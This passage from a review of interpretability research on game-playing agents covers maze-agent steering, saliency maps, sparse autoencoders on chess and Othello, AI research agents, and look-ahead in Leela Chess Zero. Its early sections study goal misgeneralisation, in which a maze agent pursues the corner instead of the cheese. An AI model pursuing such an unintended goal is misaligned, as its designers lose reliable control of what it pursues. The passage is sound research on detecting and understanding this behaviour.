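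They built these paths by hand to imitate different kinds of agent, so the results validate the formula but don't establish anything about a trained network. The method also requires a list of every goal the agent might have. This list is easy to write for a small grid, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation more loosely, in a way that also applies outside reinforcement learning. They call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent is capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. They state that this doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. Researchers have to examine the network to find out whether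 it does.

### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region of the maze. The agent's network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image of the maze.

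They first studied the agent's behaviour by running it in 10,000 random mazes and keeping those with a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. They also removed mazes with cheese in the 5×5 region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of these, so it was far from indifferent to cheese, even though it sometimes walked away from it.

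To find out what affected the choice, the researchers used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a maze and converts the total into a probability. A regression using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese.

| Distance | Weight in the regression | Accuracy without this feature |
|---|---|---|
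| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three weights are negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact sizes of the weights, because the distances are strongly correlated with each other.

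The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most interesting feature. It shouldn't matter to an agent whose only goal is to collect its reward quickly, since the agent has to walk along the corridors. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese which looks close attracts the agent more, even when the route is long, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Removing the feature lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. They also ran the regression on 13 networks, including this one, trained with different cheese regions. The weight on straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two features had negative weights in all 13.

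They then looked at the activations about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in total. They inspected the channels visually and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes similar maps for plans in a Sokoban network, where channels mark where a box will go next.

If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, patching them from another maze where the cheese is in the same place shouldn't change the agent's behaviour. Mini and colleagues tried this in 200 mazes. The agent's preferred move at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

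A second measurement, the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all the open squares in 30 mazes, gave weaker results. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 1.26 per cent with it in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The position of the cheese therefore matters for the identified channels and not for the random ones. But most of the effect of replacing the identified channels remains when the cheese hasn't moved, so they probably carry other information as well. The average may understate the effect at junctions because it includes many corridor squares where there is little to decide.

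### Redirecting the mouse

Next, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

(π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₜ))^(1/t),

where π(aᵢ) is the probability of taking the correct step at point i on the direct route, and t is the number of steps. In 13×13 mazes the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

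These scores are averages per step. They are useful for comparing edits, but they don't show how often the mouse reached its target. Small chances of error add up over a long route. If a 20-step route has a score of 0.647, the probability of walking it without a wrong move is 0.647²⁰, or about 1 in 6,000. The mouse might still arrive after a detour, which the score doesn't include.

The edits raised the score for squares throughout the maze, but worked less well for targets further from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network also has mechanisms for finding cheese outside the 11 channels.

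They also used steering vectors. To make a "cheese vector", they recorded the activations with the mouse on its starting square, removed the cheese, recorded them again, and subtracted the second set from the first. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

A "top-right vector" came from comparing the original maze with a version in which the path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The paper is inconsistent about how to compute the vector, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment. Its illustration subtracts the original maze from the modified one, while its formula does the reverse.

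### One maze, step by step

In the maze generated from seed 0, for example, the mouse starts at the bottom left, the cheese is on the left-hand side, and the two paths separate near the middle. Without any edits, the mouse goes to the cheese if it is nearby. Otherwise the mouse heads right but stops well below the top-right region, so even "go to the top-right corner" only approximately describes its behavior.

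Let A be the activations on the starting square with the cheese present, and N the activations with it removed. The cheese vector is A − N. Subtracting it on the starting square gives

A − (A − N) = N,

so the agent is bound to act there as if the cheese were missing. This first step is simply algebra and provides no evidence about the network.

The second step is more informative because the mouse is now on a different square, with new activations A′ and N′. Subtracting the old vector gives A′ − (A − N), which equals N′ only if the cheese contributes the same amount to the activations from both squares. Throughout this maze, the edited mouse behaved as if the cheese were absent, so the cheese's contribution seems to depend very little on where the mouse is.

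The same vector also worked in the maze from seed 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position. In general, a vector worked in a new maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. In the maze from seed 7, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as removing the cheese, so "hides the cheese" does not fully describe what the vector does.

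Editing channel 55 in the seed 0 maze redirects the mouse reliably to targets in the top half, but less reliably to targets in the bottom half. This maze may also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers used it to choose the strength of the edit.

### Is it a goal or a location?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. But the channels might just record where the cheese is. Someone looking for their keys will go to the kitchen if a friend tells them the keys are there. The friend has changed what they believe about the keys without changing what they want.

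Several results fit this explanation better. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it does nothing, which makes sense if the network already registers the cheese, but is odd if the vector measures how strongly the agent wants it. The mouse also sometimes ignores an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This suggests a later part of the network determines whether the location affects the next move.

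One reply is that the goal of an agent this simple may be only a circuit that draws it towards whatever location the channels mark. On that view, changing the location does change the goal. The disagreement is partly about words, but a researcher could make it more concrete by training the agent further with a penalty for touching cheese, then repeating the edit to channel 55. The mouse should now avoid the marked square if the channel records where the cheese is, but still go there if the channel marks a place to go.

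An edit to an agent's activations may change its target without containing any information about that target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent for Heist, another Procgen game. The agent must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to reach a gem. When the author removed the locks and put each object in a separate arm of a maze, the agent still went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94 per cent of the time.

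The number 4.8 contains no information about the green key or its location. The author's explanation is that activations in this network rise as the agent collects objects, so raising all of them imitates a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. But the author cautions that the edit may not use the agent's normal mechanism.

Another experiment in the same study used more ordinary values. The author set activations to zero in parts of the maze, and the agent avoided those parts whichever object was there. These activations seem to mark places worth visiting, without specifying what is in them. The Heist network also had no separate channels for each object at this stage, unlike the maze network, which had cheese channels. Most of these results come from a single checkpoint of one network, so it isn't clear how common this arrangement is.

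### A larger agent in a more open game

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the agent must survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. It has no single final goal, and many tasks depend on others. To make a pickaxe, for example, the agent first needs wood and a crafting table. One researcher chose it hoping that an agent would learn a general ability to reason towards a goal, which could then be redirected. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It had about 5 million weights and trained for a billion steps.

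The researcher first trained linear probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or make. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the situation and the agent's inventory often make the next task obvious. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

Editing the network's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent a little further with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the retrained copy. When the researcher repeated the extra training with different seeds, many of the same weights changed. In most cases, transferring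 the weights for two tasks at once made the agent pursue both.

The researcher concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which can be partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning that can be pointed at a new goal. The failure of the probes is only modest evidence that it lacks such reasoning, for the same reasons as in chess. The weight transfers are also limited evidence, because the extra training penalised changes to the weights, which encouraged a solution that altered only a few of them. The experiment shows that a small change can produce a new preference, but not that the altered weights already held the agent's goals.

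### Several goals, one goal or a reflex?

Mini and colleagues interpret the maze agent as having several goals, with the situation determining which one it pursues. Its training makes this plausible. The cheese could be anywhere in the 5×5 region, so the agent had to learn both to head for the corner from a distance and to approach the cheese once it was near. Outside the training mazes, these two habits can lead the agent in different directions.

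However, an agent with a single objective could also switch between destinations. Suppose it values the cheese at a and the corner at b, and the cheese is m steps away and the corner n steps away. With a discount factor γ, it should choose the cheese whenever

γᵐa > γⁿb.

Its choice would then vary from maze to maze, and a regression on distances could predict it. So being able to predict the choice doesn't show that the agent has more than one goal.

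This kind of agent would ignore straight-line distance, though, which is why the third feature in the regression matters so much. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so a delay of 50 steps reduces a reward's value by only about 5 per cent. At this rate, the number of steps would change the agent's choice only when a and b were almost equal. The weight on steps in the regression therefore fits this simple model poorly, unless the agent learned a much steeper discount than the one used in training.

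Pairs of mazes would test this more directly than a regression. Mini and colleagues show one pair with the same straight-line distances but a longer path to the cheese in one maze, where the mouse is far less likely to go for the cheese. Repeating the reverse comparison, with equal paths and different straight-line distances, in hundreds of mazes would separate the two explanations. Adding a third attractive object would also help, because an agent with a single fixed ranking shouldn't prefer the cheese to the corner, the corner to the new object, and the new object to the cheese when the distances are all equal.

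The remaining possibility is that the mouse has a reflex towards cheese. This can't be a simple pull in a straight line, because in many mazes the mouse walks away from the cheese in order to reach it. But these mazes have no loops, so each has only one route to the cheese. In a maze with two routes, a researcher could block the shorter one after the mouse had set off. If the mouse turned round and took the other route, it would show the flexibility that people usually associate with a goal.

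The maze agent cannot keep to an earlier decision, because it has no memory and has to work out its destination again on every square. The Craftax agent receives a record of its recent observations, so it could in principle stick to a task it has already begun. A researcher could test this by giving it the same current observation after two different histories, one of gathering wood and one of hunting, and comparing what it does next.

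## Can small games test interpretability methods?

Researchers can also use a well-understood game to test whether the tools for studying agents, such as probes, patches and steering vectors, give correct answers. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) calls for better ways of evaluating interpretability methods, because there are no correct explanations to compare their results with. In a game, a program can compute labels from the rules, and researchers can check a method's results against them.

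### Stories from saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made these maps for agents that play Atari games. They blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the output changed. The agents used an actor-critic design, so the maps could show saliency for the policy in blue and for the value estimate in red. The researchers also used the maps to look for the causes of bad decisions in agents that played poorly.

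Viewers can easily read too much into a saliency map. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel so that the ball reaches the top layers. If the map highlights the tunnel, a viewer may conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how often researchers test such conclusions. They found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

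Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and how it should therefore behave. A researcher can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds. The team did this with ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly. Moving the bricks in ToyBox produces an ordinary screen, whereas blurring part of the screen creates an image that the game would never show, so it is unclear what the network's response to the blurred image means.

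They tested three stories on agents for Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

| Story | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels | Shift or mirror the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle | The tunnel's saliency depended on its location |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | Play got worse by varying amounts, but saliency followed much the same pattern |
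| The Amidar agent looks out for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | Saliency hardly changed with distance |

For the second story, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.041 to 0.274. For the third, Atrey and colleagues first looked at 1,000 frames of normal play. One of the five enemies was somewhat more salient when it was close, with a correlation of −0.275. (They also print −0.298 for another enemy, but the p-value beside it fits −0.030, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) When they changed the enemies' positions, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039.

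These results are stronger evidence against the explanations drawn from the saliency maps than against the maps themselves. The agent may respond to a tunnel only where tunnels usually appeared during training, in which case a map that fades when the tunnel moves is accurate. Changing the score did make the agent play worse, so the maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, but they couldn't show how the agent used it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which then need a separate test. To test the maps themselves, a researcher would need a network whose computation is already known, as in the corridor example.

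### How a game can mark a sparse autoencoder

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used chess and Othello to score sparse autoencoder features, which people usually have to interpret by hand.

Their networks were small language models, not reinforcement-learning agents. They were trained without any reward to predict the next part of a written game record, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. But they suit this test in one respect, because the records list only the moves and the network has to compute where the pieces are. AlphaZero receives the board as input, so finding "a knight stands on f3" inside its network would be much less impressive.

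The autoencoder takes the 512 activations h after the sixth of the network's eight layers and calculates

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z gives the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Karvonen and colleagues used dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise the average of

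‖h − ĥ‖₂ + λ‖z‖₁.

This is the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity as before, except that the error isn't squared. The formula doesn't use chess labels, so they can later serve as an independent test.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some feature stands for a knight on f3. In this invented example, there are 10,000 positions, and 2,000 of them have a knight on f3. The feature is active in 1,000 positions, of which 960 have the knight. Precision is the fraction of the feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the knights that it picks up:

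precision = 960 / 1,000 = 0.96

recall = 960 / 2,000 = 0.48

F₁ = 2 × 0.96 × 0.48 / (0.96 + 0.48) = 0.64

The F₁ score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Here the feature has high precision but misses half the knights, perhaps because it is active only when there is also a pawn on e4.

Now suppose a second feature is active in 900 other positions, 864 of them with the knight. If the researcher counts the knight as present whenever either feature is active, 1,824 of the 1,900 answers are correct. Precision stays at 0.96, recall rises to 0.91, and F₁ to 0.94.

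Karvonen and colleagues use two scores, which would differ in this case. Coverage is the average F₁ of the best single feature for each property, so the knight would contribute 0.64. Board reconstruction combines every feature that is at least 95 per cent precise for a property. They chose these features on 1,000 games, then used them to rebuild the board in 1,000 other games and calculated F₁ for the result. An autoencoder that splits a concept into several reliable features can therefore do well on reconstruction and badly on coverage.

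### What the scores depend on

The board properties were the presence of each type of piece on each square, which gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello. These are the best results:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
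| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The exact chess figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.41 and 0.67 for the autoencoder on the trained network, but the probes did better on either set of figures. Unlike the autoencoders, the probes were trained with the labels. Their success still shows that the information was in the activations and that the autoencoders missed some of it.

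The scores also helped to compare autoencoders. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well by older measures, which count the active features and check how well the network still predicts moves from the reconstruction, but the larger ones scored higher on the board-game measures. So did autoencoders trained with a new method called p-annealing, which replaces the penalty λ‖z‖₁ with λΣzᵢᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, a feature with strength 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as one with strength 1, but at p = 0.2 it adds only 1.3 times as much. The penalty then comes closer to counting the active features, and puts less pressure on the autoencoder to weaken the strong ones.

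A badly designed answer key can produce a high score for the wrong reason. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the number of moves played is enough to predict much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left these pieces out of the answer key. Including them raised the reconstruction score for the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, from 0.01 to 0.52.

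They also tested properties that matter for strategy. An autoencoder's best feature for "the player can give check" had an F₁ of 0.54, compared with 0.52 when the network was untrained. A feature that was always active would also score 0.52 if a check were available in 35 per cent of positions, so the score may mostly reflect how common the property is. For "the player is in check", the scores were 1.00 with training and 0.13 without. But the game records mark a checking move with a plus sign, so the network can copy the answer from the text without working out which pieces attack the king.

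### Features in agents trained by reward

Autoencoders have also produced features from networks that learned by playing, though the tests of those features are weaker. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for features that distinguish good plans from bad ones in Leela Chess Zero, which learns from self-play. For each starting position, he recorded the network's activations some moves into a good continuation and a worse one, and joined each set to those from the starting position.

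His autoencoder divides its features into a common group c and a differentiating group d. Along with the usual terms for accuracy and sparsity, the loss includes

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁,

where + and − mark the two continuations and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The first term penalises common features that differ between the continuations. The second penalises differentiating features that are active in both. For example, a d feature with strengths 3 and 0 adds nothing, while one with strengths 3 and 2 adds 6.

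If the division worked, a classifier should tell good continuations from bad ones using d but not c. Poupart's table gives F₁ scores of 0.566 for d and 0.537 for c, but he writes that c did better. Either way, the two scores hardly differ, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if good and bad continuations were equally common. He also interprets a few hand-picked features by looking at the positions that activate them most, including one feature that seems to respond to rook threats. He could have calculated precision and recall for that feature with a short program that detects rook threats.

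Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, did calculate them, for an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to put each of nine objects on a board into one of four buckets. A hidden rule determines the correct bucket for each shape, and the game only accepts or rejects each move. Tan and colleagues used two rules, and no shape has the same correct bucket under both. For instance, circles go into bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent can therefore guess a rule on its first move and switch to the other if the game rejects that move.

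The agent was a six-layer transformer that first imitated a scripted player and then trained on reward for 10,000 episodes. In example episodes, it followed this guess-and-switch strategy. Tan and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on its activations with the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the agent's list of scores for the possible actions, G is a linear function that predicts those scores from the features, and α is 0.1. For each shape and bucket, they pooled all the features with a precision of at least 0.8.

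| | Recall of the pooled features | Precision of the pooled features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive given the precision, since about half the times a pool was active, the agent was choosing a different bucket. Pooling can lower precision even if every feature is reliable. For example, if two features are each active ten times and correct the same eight times, but make different mistakes, the pool is active 12 times and correct in only 8 of them.

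A bigger problem is that the labels describe the agent's own choices, and the last term of the loss encourages the autoencoder to keep information about those choices. The eight scored concepts do not include the hidden rule, which the agent has to infer. Tan and colleagues show some features that fit the strategy. One is active when the agent begins by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. But a feature for that move would look the same as a feature for a guess about the rule. A better test would check whether any feature indicates the rule after a rejection, before the agent chooses an object. Setting that feature to zero would then show whether the agent needs it to switch.

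### Tracing a circuit in MiniGrid

One researcher tried the circuit methods developed for language models on a decision transformer, a network that learns offline from records of another agent's play. At each step, it receives an observation and a target for the reward still to come. It should play well when the target is high and imitate a bad player when the target is low.

The first task was a MiniGrid world in which the player must reach a green square without hitting walls or moving obstacles. The network had one layer, with two attention heads (parts that move information between pieces of the input) and a processing block called an MLP. The researcher removed some standard parts of the network so that its preference for going forward rather than turning right was a simple sum of contributions from its components.

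Ablations gave surprisingly clear results. Without one head, the network ran into obstacles even when its target was 0.9. With a target of −1, it was supposed to avoid the green square, but removing the other head made it enter the square from above. When it approached from the left, removing the MLP had this effect instead. No single "goal avoidance" component therefore explained the behavior, which the researcher could discover because the game allowed tests from both directions.

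The researcher could also trace part of the behaviour back to the input. MiniGrid describes each square with an object number and a colour number. For the square directly in front, the network multiplied the object number by 0.27 and the colour number by −0.742, then added the results to its preference for going forward:

| In front | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to going forward |
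|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Green square | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This direct route strongly discourages walking into walls but slightly encourages walking into obstacles, which helps explain why avoiding obstacles depended on an attention head. It also suggests why earlier versions of the network had avoided the green square along with the obstacles. The input encoded obstacles as 6 and goals as 8, so an obstacle produced three quarters of the signal that a goal did. Giving each type of object its own yes-or-no input would have avoided this.

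The researcher described the work as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and had adjusted the training to make the network easier to interpret. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* moves on to a three-layer network called MemoryDT, in a task where the player sees an object and must then go to it in one of two places. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* reports extensive structure in how this network represents its observations. It presents the basic results with confidence, but is more tentative about how they relate to language models.

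### Withholding the answers

Published findings about a game-playing agent can also serve as an answer key for testing AI systems that act as researchers. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether model-free agents form internal plans and how these plans guide behaviour. The question came from Bush and colleagues, who had found that their agent does form plans. Du and Chung withheld the findings, turned off web access, and divided the main results into 11 points before running their own system.

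That system, called Station, starts with six language models that choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. A supervisor makes each model keep to a direction for a minimum period, and the models must regularly review their own work. Du and Chung ran every system three times and gave the other systems at least as much experiment time as Station used on average. The table gives the average percentage of points each system recovered.

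| System | Probing (4 points) | How plans form (4) | Interventions (3) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 99.1 | 63.9 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 52.8 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 41.7 | 8.3 | 0 | 18.2 |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |

Without the supervisor and the reviews, Station's average fell to 57.9 per cent. Even with them, it missed the finding that the Sokoban agent plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Du and Chung report that Station's models generally found concepts similar to those in the original study, but struggled to use them for deeper explanations. Early on, the other systems often chose unsuitable concepts to probe, which held back their later experiments.

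A language model marked the reports. As a check, a co-author of the Sokoban study marked six of them without knowing which system had written each one, and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 points. Chung co-wrote both studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable. Station's models may also have seen the findings in training, because some of them have knowledge cutoffs later than April 2025, when the Sokoban study appeared. Du and Chung reply that the other systems used the same families of models and did much worse, and that a point counted only if the report gave experimental evidence for it. Recall alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole score, but a partly remembered result could still have helped Station choose what to test.

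Some of the 11 points also depend on using a particular method. One requires a probe that reads a small area of the board, and another requires steering with the probe's own weights. A system that demonstrated the same plans by activation patching could lose marks. The question also mentioned internal plans, so the systems didn't have to think of looking for them.

### Concepts nobody labelled

If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts on a known list, that is some evidence that it could also find concepts nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues trained their autoencoders without the labels, so the autoencoders would have learned the same features if nobody had written the list.

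But the concepts on the list are ones that people can name and program, so they are not a random sample of what a network has learned. Most of Karvonen and colleagues' properties concern a single piece on a single square. The autoencoders did much worse on properties that involve several pieces, with reconstruction scores of 0.13 for forks and 0.20 for pins. The probes also did relatively badly on these, at 0.68 and 0.67, so the network itself may not represent them clearly. If the unknown concepts are more like forks than like a knight on f3, the main scores overestimate the chance of finding them.

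Labels can also describe the board in different terms from those the network uses. One chess feature was active for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents an opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank. Labels that ignored whose turn it was would make this feature look unreliable. Researchers had already found this problem in Othello, where linear probes worked better with the labels "mine" and "yours" than with "black" and "white".

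A feature that matches no label could be noise or a discovery, and neither coverage nor reconstruction is enough to determine which. Du and Chung's study shows how hard it is to judge ideas that go beyond the answer key. Station's models made 24 research proposals that didn't overlap with the 11 points, and one of the Sokoban study's authors scored 75 per cent of them 1 or 2 out of 5, saying that they focused too much on minor details. These scores reflect one expert's opinion of what is worth studying, and a low-scoring proposal could still lead to a correct result.

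Holding back some labels would make the test harder. A researcher could choose the autoencoder's settings using only the positions of pieces, then score it on pins, forks and threats. This would show whether success carries over from simple concepts to more complex ones, although people would still have chosen both sets of concepts.

It is also possible to estimate how much the labels leave out. Karvonen and colleagues measure how well the network predicts moves when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

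loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the network's normal prediction error, H* is the error with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the error with the activations set to zero. A researcher could repeat this using only the features that match a label. If the score fell from 0.95 to 0.60, for example, the network's predictions would depend heavily on features that the answer key doesn't cover. The researcher could then add those features back a few at a time, starting with the ones that raise the score most, and examine the positions that activate them.

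## Do the findings hold in larger games and networks?

The maze network had 3.5 million weights and received the whole maze in a single image. Findings from such an agent may not hold in a much larger network, or in a game where no one can calculate the best move for every position. Full-size chess is a useful test because its rules are as exact as a gridworld's, but the game is far too large to solve.

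Most of this work uses the open chess program Leela Chess Zero. The version in the studies below has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, roughly 30 times as many as the maze network. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, as a language model does with a word or part of a word. After every layer it holds 768 activations for each square, or 49,152 in total. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head has a 64×64 grid of attention entries (4,096 in total) that set how much information each square takes from every other.

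In competition, Leela combines the network with tree search. The researchers switched the search off and studied the policy alone, so any look-ahead they found, meaning any use of expected later moves to choose the current one, had to happen inside the network.

### Traces of a later move

For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning move and a best line of play for both sides. They discarded puzzles that a smaller version of the Leela network could solve, because simple habits might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the full network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the correct line. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in 40.

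In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations on h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

To test this, the researchers made altered boards by changing a single piece or square. They kept changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but a small effect on the weaker network's, so that the difference would depend on something more than a simple habit. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

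ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the network gives to that move.

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

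Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the single attention entry for that connection to zero, which lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. This effect was much larger than that of removing the head's other 4,095 entries together. But the connection had a smaller effect in most puzzles, so it can be only part of the explanation.

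They found a broader effect in heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves. By inspection, they identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the move's target square, but left the connection to the square the rook came from. This should hide the consequences of the move but not the move itself. In 60 per cent of the puzzles with more than three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

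Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would go. It gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h₁),

plus a constant, where h_y is the list of activations on square y, h₁ the list on the first move's target square, and U and V are tables of learned weights. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights. The comparison matters more than usual for a probe this large, since U and V together have about 49,000 weights.

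Probing, patching and ablation therefore all still worked at this scale, but the researchers can't say how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions or exactly what algorithm it uses. Their filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square that the solver had just moved to, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent. Patching the target square of the opponent's reply had little effect, which is odd because the third move only makes sense after that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation.

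### Longer and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated the experiments with longer puzzles. Patching the target square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Probes for the seventh move (the solver's fourth) did better than on a random network, but their accuracy was low. Cruz concludes that this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

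He also sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square, and this made the mechanism look less general. L12H12 is important when the opponent captures the piece just moved and the solver then plays somewhere else. Patching any single head has little effect when all three moves go to different squares, or when the solver captures the piece the opponent has just moved. L12H12 also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more active in the rest.

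L12H12 seems to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or later in the line. Cruz interprets this as a general mechanism the network reuses at different depths. The response could also reflect a learned association between a capture and a typical follow-up. Cruz acknowledges that he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching patterns.

To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines at once. However, when two moves share nearly all the probability, making one less likely has to make the other more likely. So the result shows that each line's later moves affect the network's choice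 of its first move, but it doesn't show a step in which the network compares the lines.

Cruz also observed that L12H12 often moved information along the best line, even in puzzles where Leela chose a different move.

### Correct moves that disappear

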